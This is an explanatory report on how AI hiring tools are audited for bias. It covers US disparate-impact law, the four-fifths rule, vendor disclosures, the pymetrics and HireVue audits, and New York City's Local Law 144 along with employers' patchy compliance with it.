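# Auditing AI hiring tools: how it is done and why it often falls short

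## Hiring tools, discrimination law and the purpose of an audit

A hiring tool is software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends job applicants using statistical or machine-learning methods. Employers use these tools mainly to reduce a large number of applications to a number that people can handle. A bias audit checks whether such a tool treats groups of applicants differently, for instance whether it recommends Black applicants less often than white ones. The companies that build the tools, hired auditing firms and academic researchers all run these audits. They differ on what to measure and whose data to use, and an audit can miss discrimination even if all its calculations are correct.

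Employers tested applicants long before they had software to do it. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice from the Chinese civil service examinations, through the US government's testing of soldiers in two world wars, to the cognitive and personality tests of postwar industry. Concerns about fairness also predate the software. Cognitive tests have disadvantaged minority applicants since employers widely adopted them, often when those applicants would have done the job about as well as their white competitors. American law on hiring discrimination developed around such tests, and auditors of hiring software still use its terms.

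### Where the software sits

Hiring has four stages, though the boundaries between them are blurry. Employers build a pool of candidates (sourcing), narrow it to the people worth interviewing (screening), interview them, and decide who gets an offer (selection). Vendors sell software for every stage, but screening draws the most concern because software can reject an applicant there without anyone looking at the application.

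Screening tools differ mostly in their inputs. Some are questionnaires, with personality items or small workplace dilemmas. Others have applicants play puzzles or simple video games and infer traits from how they play, including their reaction times. In video interviews, applicants record answers to set questions, and the software analyses their words and may also analyse their voice and face. Résumé scorers compare a résumé with the job description or with the records of earlier hires. The newest tools pass the résumé or an interview transcript to a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, which returns a score or a summary. All these tools produce much the same kind of output, a number, a rank or a label, so auditors can apply the same arithmetic to a puzzle game and a résumé scorer.

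*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a May 2026 article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a typical process. Job seekers' applications go to the vendor, whose models make predictions, and the employer gets back a label of "recommend" or "do not recommend".

It is hard to tell how many US employers use AI in hiring. Stanford HAI says 90% use it for screening but gives no source for the figure. Most of the other numbers come from companies that sell help with résumés. One of these, Resume Genius, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members for 2026 and found that 87% used AI in at least one part of recruitment, while 58% used it to screen résumés. The 58% figure is the better guide to screening, since the 87% could include managers who only use a chatbot to draft job adverts. In an August 2025 survey that HR Tech Feed reported,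 57% of respondents said their company used AI in hiring, and 79% of those companies used it on résumés, which is about 45% of the whole sample. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, based on a March 2026 survey of 1,000 human resources employees, reports that 73% use AI in hiring decisions. A fair estimate is that about half of US employers screen résumés with AI, though the true share could be well above or below that.

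The surveys agree even less on whether the software decides alone. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, CPA Practice Advisor's write-up of another Resume Genius survey, reports that only 6% of hiring managers said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review, while 19% said it screened some people out by rules that humans had set. Yet WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants automatically before anyone reviews them. Wording may account for part of the gap, since a filter for a required license is both a human rule and an automatic rejection, but hardly for all of it. An auditor has to find out how much the software decides at each employer. If it rejects people by itself, its output is the outcome, but if recruiters can overrule it, the tool's figures may differ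 from the employer's.

### Who does what

The vendor builds the tool and sells or licenses it. The employer often supplies data about its own staff and chooses what the model should predict, such as sales or length of stay. It may also set the score below which nobody gets an interview, and changing that cut-off can change how different groups fare even if the model stays the same. Under federal law, employers are ultimately legally responsible for their hiring decisions, as Raghavan and colleagues point out, so vendors have a reason to sell tools that help their customers avoid lawsuits. Some vendors of video tools have bought their facial analysis from another company and lack the means to examine it thoroughly themselves.

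An auditor checks the tool and reports the findings, but usually can't stop anyone from using it. Regulators enforce the law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against discrimination at work. In New York City, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required yearly independent bias audits of certain hiring and promotion tools.

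Each employer is responsible for its own hiring, but many employers use tools from the same vendor. The Stanford researchers followed 4 million applications that one vendor's tool had assessed, for 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. Few of those employers are likely to know how the vendor's models behave at the others.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers distinguish two forms, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of one of those characteristics. A tool that lowered applicants' scores because they were women would be a clear example. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The disadvantage itself,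 whether or not it is justified, is called adverse impact.

The idea of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a standard intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company, reasoning that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives behind them.

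Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991, and a case that goes the distance now has three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to much of the doctrine, sets them out with the statutory text:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Pointing at a lopsided workforce does not suffice. In *Wards Cove* (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery, the Supreme Court rejected a claim that rested on such figures alone. With a hiring tool, the applicant would have to isolate the effect of, say, the video score.
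2. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. *Wards Cove* had let employers get by with producing some evidence, and Congress put the burden of proof back on them in 1991. An employer would normally meet it by showing that the tool's scores predict or reflect good work.
3. If the employer manages that, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less adverse impact. The usual name for this is a less discriminatory alternative.

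The law makes employers liable for adverse impact only if it is, as Raghavan and colleagues put it, unjustified or avoidable. An audit that finds a disparity provides evidence for the first step, showing that an impact exists, but it may not help with the other two, which ask whether the impact was justified and whether it could have been avoided.

The two prohibitions can also conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam on which white candidates did better, because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose such a suit. An employer that finds a disparity in its hiring tool has to consider both risks when deciding how to respond.

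For the details, employers and agencies have relied for almost fifty years on the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted together. Their future is in doubt because the Office of Legal Counsel, in its opinion of June 9, 2026, told the EEOC that they are unconstitutional. The office argues that the guidelines expose employers to liability for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push them to hire by race. It says that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that selection procedures such as aptitude tests count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. On that reading, almost any hiring tool with a plausible link to the job would survive step two. The Justice Department published the opinion together with a statement from the EEOC chair welcoming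 it.

Former leaders of the federal equal-employment agencies disagree. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they reply that the Supreme Court has for years treated the two prohibitions as compatible, and that the office relied on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. Their position is stronger on at least one practical point, since the opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts, and the 1991 text is still in force. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact, because they will still face liability for it after the guidelines are gone.

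The EEOC's enforcement plan now gives priority to disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. That leaves disparate impact claims largely to private plaintiffs and to states and cities with their own laws. The federal personnel office, OPM, has struck references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, and the EEOC plans to rescind its version of them. The National Law Review, writing before the EEOC had issued a final rule, gave projected dates of November 2026 for final action and January 2027 for the rescission to take effect.

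### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Whatever happens to the guidelines, their calculations are now widely used elsewhere. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the audits that employers published under Local Law 144, gives an example in which a hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The impact ratio for women is therefore 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8.

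| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 |

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in the example is exactly 0.8, so the rule does not flag the tool. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the rule would have flagged it.

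The difference of one applicant means little. The rule is not the legal test for discrimination, and the EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb". Under the Uniform Guidelines, a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact, and a larger one might not count if it is based on very few people.

### Whether the score means anything

An impact ratio does not show whether the people who advanced can do the work. Showing that requires evidence of validity, meaning evidence that a score indicates how well a person would perform in the job. The guidelines accept three forms of this evidence.

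An employer establishes criterion validity by showing statistically that scores correlate with a measure of performance that matters, such as sales figures. A test has content validity if it samples the job itself, as when a programmer has to write code in an interview. For construct validity, the employer argues that the test measures an underlying trait, such as leadership, and that the job requires that trait. Many tools built on games or video depend on construct validity. In the leadership example, this requires evidence both that the software measures leadership and that leaders do better in the job.

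Such a study takes a lot of work. The Office of Legal Counsel, which considers the burden absurd, counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the guidelines for criterion validity, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity. But the guidelines don't require a validity study where a procedure has no adverse impact, so an employer wouldn't have to validate a tool that advances every group at about the same rate, even if it were nearly worthless as a predictor of performance.

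Differential validity means that a score predicts performance better for one group than for another. Suppose a sales test ranks men fairly accurately but its scores for women are close to noise, and the employer interviews the top 40% of each group. The impact ratio is 1.0, yet the women chosen for interviews are close to a random sample of the women who applied, and many of the best are rejected. Raghavan and colleagues argue that differential validity should be a top-level concern in examining any assessment, and that vendors have little incentive to look for it as long as the law focuses on adverse impact. Detecting it requires data on how people in each group performed after they were hired, because selection rates don't reveal it.

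### Who carries out the audit

Vendors test their own tools, usually before employers use them on real applicants. Typically a vendor builds a model, compares its results across groups, changes the model or the data if it finds adverse impact, and tests again. The vendor has better access to the tool than anyone else, and only the vendor can fix the problems it finds. But it also has a product to sell, and it can generally choose how much of the results to publish.

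Local Law 144 requires an audit by a hired independent firm. The firm works mostly from records that the employer or vendor provides, and auditors have complained of trouble getting the data they need. Auditors also vary in how independent they are. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the research paper behind the Stanford article, mentions a study funded by the vendor pymetrics, in which external researchers inspected seven of the company's models and confirmed that it had constrained the models in training to avoid adverse impact.

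Outsiders can also test without anyone's cooperation. In an altered-résumé test, researchers submit applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compare the results. In one such project, which *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) describes as the largest earlier study of hiring decisions, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. The employers could not choose the data or prepare for the test. But the researchers see only who hears back, and cannot easily tell whether software or a recruiter made the choice.

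Hired auditors and outside testers nearly always examine a tool after it is finished, by studying its outputs. By then, the vendor and the employer have already decided what the tool predicts and which data it uses.

### What people want from an audit

An employer reading an audit wants to know whether a rejected applicant could make out a discrimination case over this tool, for these jobs and with this cut-off. A sensible employer also wants to know whether the tool finds good staff. An impact ratio is relevant to the legal question, but it doesn't measure how well the tool identifies good staff.

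One of the 60 women the tool turned down in the example may want to know whether it would have advanced her had she been a man, or whether it misjudged her ability. She can't learn either from the figure of 0.8, which describes the hundred women as a group. An altered-résumé test comes closer to answering her first question, but only for the invented applicants whose names the researchers switched.

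A regulator has to decide which of many employers to investigate. For that it needs figures that auditors have calculated in the same way, and a way to find companies that should have commissioned an audit but did not. An official who sees the ratio of 0.8 on one employer's website learns only that someone calculated it. The official would still have to find out whether the score had any validity, whether a better alternative was available, and how many other employers use the same tool without publishing anything.

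## How vendors say they test their own tools

Vendors keep their models and the employee records they are built on private, so outsiders know about the testing mostly from what vendors say. In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues systematically collected those statements from the websites of companies that sold algorithmic assessments of job applicants.

### Eighteen vendors in April 2019

They began with the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a database of companies, and added 22 more from two reports on hiring technology. Of these 322 companies, 39 had no English-language website. Most of the others, such as job boards, did not sell assessments for the screening stage, which left 45. Twenty-two of those had no obvious predictive technology or no explicit assessment, and another five published too little to classify, which left 18 vendors.

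Fourteen of the 18 vendors had 50 or fewer employees. Known funding ranged from about $1 million to $93 million for HireVue, which sells video interviews and games. Eleven vendors used questionnaires, six used games and six analysed video, with some using more than one of these methods.

The researchers followed every internal link on each site, downloaded the reports and watched the webinars. They had five questions:

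1. What does the assessment take in: answers, video, gameplay? (features)
2. What outcome or quality does it predict? (target)
3. Whose data did the vendor build it on? (training data)
4. What does the vendor publish about validation? (validation)
5. What does it promise about bias, and how does it keep the promise? (fairness)

| Subject | What the website disclosed | Vendors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
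| Target and training data | Custom or customizable assessments | 15 |
| | Assessments built on the client's employee data (included in the 15) | 8 |
| Validation | Nothing | 13 |
| | A bare claim to have validated | 2 |
| | Some description, a small case study or several studies | 3 |
| Fairness | Nothing about bias | 3 |
| | Bias mentioned in general terms | 8 |
| | Compliance or adverse impact, without the four-fifths rule | 4 |
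| | The four-fifths rule by name | 3 |

Fifteen vendors mentioned bias, though some meant the bias of human recruiters. Only seven discussed compliance or adverse impact for their own assessments. Only HireVue, PredictiveHire and pymetrics named the four-fifths rule. Every vendor that made a concrete claim about fairness defined it as similar outcomes across groups, which leaves out differential validity.

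Some of the claims were little more than slogans. PredictiveHire's site said that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable." Koru, which scored applicants on seven traits such as grit, said that none of its panels since 2015 had shown bias against women or minorities.

Vendors published even less about validation. Good&Co did best, publishing fairly rigorous studies of its personality test and a detailed comparison of scores across demographic groups. But it published nothing similar for the algorithm that turned those scores into recommendations based on "culture fit".

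The 13 vendors with blank entries may still have validated their tools. A company with ten employees, for example, may simply not have written a technical report yet. Raghavan and colleagues acknowledge that vendors may do more than they publish, and that no one can tell from a website whether a particular model has a problem. They also stress that they did not intend the paper as an exposé, since many of these vendors set out to offer something fairer than traditional hiring. The sample came mainly from a list of start-ups, so it provides little evidence about the tools that large employers build for themselves.

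### What the model learns to predict

The target and the training data matter so much because a vendor chooses them before anyone calculates an impact ratio. Suppose a vendor builds a tool for a company that wants the "best" applicants for a sales job. Someone has to decide how to measure "best" numerically, and vendors in the survey generally left that to the client. Many companies keep poor records of how their staff perform, so the target may be whatever the client has on file.

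The vendor then asks the current salespeople to take the assessment, and trains a model to find what distinguishes the strong performers. Research has found that managers' performance reviews can be biased against minorities, and a model trained on biased reviews learns to predict the bias along with the performance. Sales figures look more objective, but a salesperson with a rich territory can outsell a better one with a poor territory. *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a paper from the Washington think tank Brookings, similarly warns that a model may attribute results to people's skill when those results partly come from their surroundings.

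The training data also leave out applicants the company rejected. The vendor cannot find out how they would have performed, so the model favors applicants who resemble current employees. Employees who find time for the assessment may also differ from those who don't.

Raghavan and colleagues are sympathetic to vendors on this point. They argue that nobody has an objective measure of a good employee and that data on a fully representative set of candidates are not always available. Recruiters who work without software also rely on subjective evaluations and on a workforce shaped by past bias. This is a fair defence of using imperfect data, but it would be stronger if vendors published the data they used.

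Good&Co and Teamscope narrowed the target further, selling tools for finding applicants who would fit an existing team. Bias is hard to define when each model is based on so few people, and an auditor would in principle have to examine every team's model separately.

### Custom and pre-built tools

A vendor can avoid the quirks of one client's records by selling a pre-built assessment developed on data from many employers. This data covers a larger and more varied group of people, and the vendor can also serve clients whose workforces are too small to build a model on.

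Pooled data have their own problems. Pre-built assessments often score general traits such as openness or grit, which nobody can observe directly. The vendor has to train its model against another test of the trait, and such tests don't agree perfectly. The people in the pool may also differ from the client's applicants. Raghavan and colleagues compare recent graduates in Michigan applying for sales jobs with high school dropouts in New York applying to stock warehouses, and note that an assessment might produce a disparity in only one of these groups. Even if the vendor found no disparity, an employer therefore needs to know whose data the vendor used.

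Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off, where "bias" means systematic error rather than discrimination. A model built on 60 employees might differ noticeably from one built on another 60 (high variance). Pooling data from many companies makes the model more stable but less suited to the particular client (bias). Raghavan and colleagues see no clear best practice. They suggest that large clients are better placed for custom tools, while smaller ones may have to assume that the vendor's pool is similar enough to their own applicants.

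Koru and Plum.io tried a compromise between pre-built and custom models. They measured a fixed set of competencies, and experts then decided which ones mattered for each client's job. For an auditor, pre-built and custom models differ mainly in workload. One audit of a pre-built model can cover many clients if their applicants are similar, but each custom model needs its own audit.

### The pymetrics audit

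pymetrics sold custom models, and in 2020 it let outsiders examine how it made them. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe both the company's process and their audit of it.

A client's employees play twelve short games that pymetrics adapted from psychological studies. Pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish the high-performing employees, typically 50 to 100 people, from a comparison group drawn from its database of past players. For the bias test, it uses a separate set of players, typically more than 10,000, who have volunteered their sex and ethnicity. The company said it released a model only if the lowest impact ratio in this set was at least 0.8 both when the model passed the top half of players and when it passed the top 30%.

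Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University set out to check that claim. They received the source code, internal documents, working files from seven completed client projects, and the full data for one of them. They did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run. They wanted to know five things:

- **Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?** It did, for two sexes and five racial and ethnic categories.
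- **Do the models use demographic data as an input?** They did not.
- **Could a client get a biased model through by supplying doctored data?** A client might, for instance, have one employee play the games 50 times. The auditors tried to corrupt the training data and never got a biased model past the test.
- **Could someone at pymetrics release an unchecked model?** The software would have allowed it. The company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and on review by a second data scientist, and the auditors thought this reasonable.
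- **Does the preparation of the data distort the test?** When a player skipped a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, so the practice could have hidden a disparity. The auditors repeated the bias test with other ways of filling the gaps, and the results hardly changed.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, within the limits they had set. In the last of these tests, the model met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so an employer that interviewed only the top tenth of candidates could not assume the model would meet the rule.

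The audit had considerable limits. The auditors had agreed in advance not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of groups, such as Black women. pymetrics was interested in such combinations, but worried that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations could expose it to a lawsuit. The auditors also left out the company's yearly checks on real applicants and could not directly establish whether the volunteers in the test set resembled the people who would apply. In one of the seven projects, pymetrics had heavily modified the code for the client, and the findings do not extend to such customized versions.

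The audit's largest omission was validity. As computer scientists, Wilson and colleagues did not feel able to judge whether the games measured anything that mattered at work. pymetrics showed them validation results in a confidential presentation, and they urged the company to publish the results. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022) argue in *A Silicon Valley love triangle* that an audit of a hiring tool should test the assumptions that justify the tool as well as whether it works as intended. In this case the assumption is that how people play a game reveals something about how they will do a job.

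pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of its employees are co-authors of the paper. The auditors took precautions. The money went to the university as a grant and arrived before pymetrics saw any findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix a problem. They also say that the pymetrics staff neither wrote nor altered the methods and results. Wilson posted the contract online, on a page called *Algorithm Audits*, together with a promise not to work for the company's competitors. Brookings rated the work far above the HireVue audit but objected that it disclosed no specific bias figures for finished models. The published paper does plot the impact ratio at different cut-offs, for one model.

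### The HireVue audit

HireVue was under more pressure. EPIC's *In re HireVue* describes a complaint in which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, accused the company of falsely denying that it used facial recognition. In December 2019, after the complaint, HireVue told Fortune (2019) that it was choosing an independent auditor. It picked O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), the firm of the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms.

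ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only HireVue's pre-built assessments for students and other early-career applicants. The software scored recorded answers and games on eight competencies and ranked the applicants. The highest-ranked went on to an interview and the lowest-ranked were rejected, while a person reviewed those in between.

Much of the audit consisted of conversations. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the tool could fail and what that would mean for them. It then worked through the most serious concerns with the company and listed steps to address them.

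The method did turn up a problem that a table of impact ratios could have missed. HireVue's software set aside about 5% of video answers for a person to score because they contained too little speech. The rate differed between ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue then had the algorithm score short answers too, which closed the gap in how often answers went to a person. This may not have helped the candidates, since a human reviewer might have scored short answers more generously than the algorithm did.

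ORCAA concluded that the HireVue assessments it audited "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", and that their scores accurately predicted those that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. But ORCAA did not cover HireVue's custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as sales from a client's data, and it took HireVue's word that the company had made the promised fixes. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that ORCAA examined neither the code nor the training data. Brookings also criticises ORCAA for relying on HireVue's documentation without analysing the data independently.

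HireVue's publicity about the audit caused more trouble than the audit itself. HireVue (2021) announced in a press release that ORCAA had audited "a representative use case". But ORCAA's report describes the case as "not necessarily common or representative", because ORCAA had encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging one. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue was turning a thoughtful analysis into marketing and undermining the whole field. Readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

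HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, replied that the company had been open to any type of audit and had not limited ORCAA's access, and that ORCAA itself had asked to focus on one use. She said the chosen assessment overlapped substantially with those that most HireVue candidates take. That may well be true, and a hard case can resemble ordinary ones. But ORCAA had expressly declined to call the assessment "representative", and a customer who read only the press release would have got the wrong idea.

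Brookings points out that academics with other means of support did the more thorough of the two audits, while a firm that depended on its clients for income did the thinner one. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but auditors who depend on their clients for income do have a reason to go easy on them. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company can't fix and can no longer claim not to know about. If so, the vendors that do commission audits are probably the ones that expect to pass.

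### What vendors disclose now

HireVue now publishes much more than the survey found on its website in 2019. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), which it prepared with outside lawyers and consultants, explains how it scores interviews. A supplier's software transcribes the answers, and HireVue's language models score the text on up to 19 competencies. The company says it no longer analyses faces or tone of voice. (It had begun to phase out facial analysis before the ORCAA audit.)

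Unlike in the sales example, HireVue trained these models to match the judgements of about 60 raters, who scored recorded answers against written scales. The models therefore don't depend on any one client's records, but the raters' judgements become the standard for a good answer. HireVue says its scores closely match those of expert interviewers "but without the unconscious biases". It tries to achieve this partly by reducing score differences between groups during training. That can narrow a gap in average scores, but it does not correct any mistake the raters shared about what a good answer sounds like.

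The main accuracy figure is an average correlation of 0.69 between the models' scores and the raters', where 1 would be perfect. Squared, that is 0.48, so the models account for about half of the variation in the human scores. HireVue removed or re-scored answers on which its raters disagreed widely, which may have made the match look somewhat better than it would be in ordinary use. The figure measures agreement with people who watched the interviews, not how well high scorers went on to do the job, which is what a buyer would most like to know. HireVue says employers can check this later by comparing interview data with the performance of the people they hired.

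HireVue says it tests every model for adverse impact before use, with the four-fifths rule and several statistical tests, and that every model must pass. It does not include the results with its description of these tests. It does give figures for transcription errors, an issue the ORCAA report left unresolved. In HireVue's tests, its supplier's software gets 7 to 10% of words wrong for white, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants, compared with 15 to 30% for rival services. For non-native English speakers, HireVue reports only that its supplier did better than the alternatives.

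Once a tool is in use, HireVue can check real applicants for adverse impact only if the employer shares demographic data such as their sex and ethnicity. Without those data, it can still track whether overall scores drift up or down, but a steady average could hide a growing gap between groups.

ORCAA reported that HireVue's algorithm had begun to score short answers, but in 2025 HireVue listed answers that are not "adequately long" among those it sends to a person. It may only have changed the length threshold. The company says it monitors how often answers are sent to a person for each customer, but does not mention comparing the rate across ethnic groups, which is how the original problem was found.

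HireVue still quotes ORCAA's favourable sentence and describes the audit as "a detailed analysis of our AI technology and algorithms", although the audit looked at neither code nor training data. HireVue also cites a review by a firm of organizational psychologists, which found no critical weaknesses in how HireVue builds assessments, and another by an audit firm it does not name. To comply with New York's law, HireVue (2023) hired another firm, DCI Consulting Group, and promised to post the results.

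One vendor's document is not enough to show whether the industry has changed since 2019, especially when that vendor was the best-funded of the 18 and has faced more public criticism than most. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reviewed research on hiring technology, and its sources on vendors' claims and openness were still Raghavan and colleagues, a 2020 study that found gaps between vendors' claims and the evidence they offered, and a 2023 work on secrecy in workplace AI. Most likely, large vendors now explain their methods and bias testing in much more detail, but evidence that the scores predict job performance remains scarce.

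Some vendors still tell even their customers very little. Galdón-Clavell audited the job-matching service of Barcelona's city council, which finds candidates through the commercial platform TalentClue. Neither the council's agency nor the auditor could obtain the platform's rules for matching and ranking people, or the results of any fairness tests TalentClue had run. The agency's analysts drew up shortlists from the profiles the platform returned, and had no record of whom it had left out.

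## Working out which audits the law requires

pymetrics and HireVue chose to have their tools audited. An employer that hires in New York City may have no choice, and its first task is to work out whether Local Law 144 covers its tool. That depends on where the job is, what the software does and how much weight the employer gives to its output. Few other laws on hiring tools require an audit, though some give employers a good reason to carry one out.

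### Which tools Local Law 144 covers

New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A* (2021) defines an "automated employment decision tool" as software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI to give applicants a score, label or recommendation. The software qualifies only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The council did not define that phrase. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined it in April 2023, after two drafts and two public hearings, and most disputes about the law's scope concern that definition.

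Location is the easiest part to work out. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or is fully remote but attached to a city office. It also covers employment agencies located in the city. Employers have to notify only applicants who live in the city, so an employer filling a job in Manhattan needs an audit but doesn't have to notify an applicant who lives in New Jersey.

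The person must also have applied for a specific position, so software that searches a résumé database for promising people or invites them to apply doesn't need an audit. This exempts most of the sourcing stage, but screening is covered however early it happens.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the technical test. The software has to make a prediction, such as an applicant's likelihood of success, or sort people into classes. A computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs, or how much each one counts, to improve accuracy. A large language model that scores résumés would probably meet this definition, because a computer set the model's parameters in training. If a recruiter wrote a points system by hand, with five points for a degree and three for each year of experience, the rule probably wouldn't cover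 it, even if it badly disadvantaged some groups. Software that only transcribes an interview or converts a file does not count.

An earlier draft had covered only tools whose developers refined them through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data. The law firm Proskauer points out that the final rule dropped this condition, which widened the technical definition, but kept a narrow reading of "substantially assist or replace". An employer meets that part of the definition only if it does one of three things:

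1. It relies solely on the tool's output and considers nothing else.
2. It considers several criteria and gives the output more weight than any other.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion that it reached in another way, including one that a person reached.

Suppose an employer combines a résumé score, years of experience and a recruiter's rating. The law covers the tool if the score counts for 34% and the other two for 33% each, but not if all three count equally, because the score then no longer outweighs the others. The same people would probably get interviews either way. Coverage is harder to determine when an employer has no formula, because a recruiter who sees a score of 62 next to a résumé may not know how much it influenced the decision.

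### What a covered employer has to do

An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The rule excludes auditors who helped build, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. A vendor may arrange the audit and share the results with its customers, but the employer remains responsible for making sure the audit is done.

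Under New York's law, the auditor must at least compare how the tool treats men and women, seven racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Black women and white men. The law doesn't require figures on age or disability. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, mentions a case that the EEOC settled in 2023 over software that automatically screened out older applicants. An audit that did only what New York requires would not have tested for that.

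Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit results, or a link to one, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the number of people whose sex or ethnicity the auditor did not know, and the rates and impact ratios. The employer must also say when it began using the tool, and keep the page up for at least six months after last using it.

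At least ten business days in advance, employers must tell applicants who live in the city that they will use such a tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one fiscal year, objected that the notice period would delay urgent hiring. Its comment is posted on the city's page about the rule, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. In practice, an employer can put a general notice on its website, wait ten business days once, and then use the tool for any job it posts.

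The notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process, such as review by a human, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, entitles the applicant to an accommodation. Applicants can also write to ask what data the tool collects, where the data come from and how long the employer keeps them. If the website doesn't already give this information, the employer must answer within 30 days.

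Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The total could be higher if the city fined an employer for each applicant it failed to notify, but they found the law unclear on how to count violations.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score, and the department states that employers don't have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. One worked example in the rule uses an invented tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The tool's impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold, though the example includes only twelve of them. An employer with that result could post it, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. The employer could still be liable under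 federal, state or city discrimination law, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, not the department, handles discrimination complaints under the city's law.

### What 155 students found

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added others such as leading providers of internships, removed those far from New York, and took a random sample of 391. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, and recorded anything that looked like an audit report or a notice. The researchers then checked what the students had found.

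| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students found the search slow and frustrating, and often ran out of time after clicking through 17 pages or more. Some employers put the information in a web page footer or a careers FAQ, and others mixed it in with privacy notices and diversity statements. Several apparent notices were actually statements that the company did not use such tools, or did not rely on them alone.

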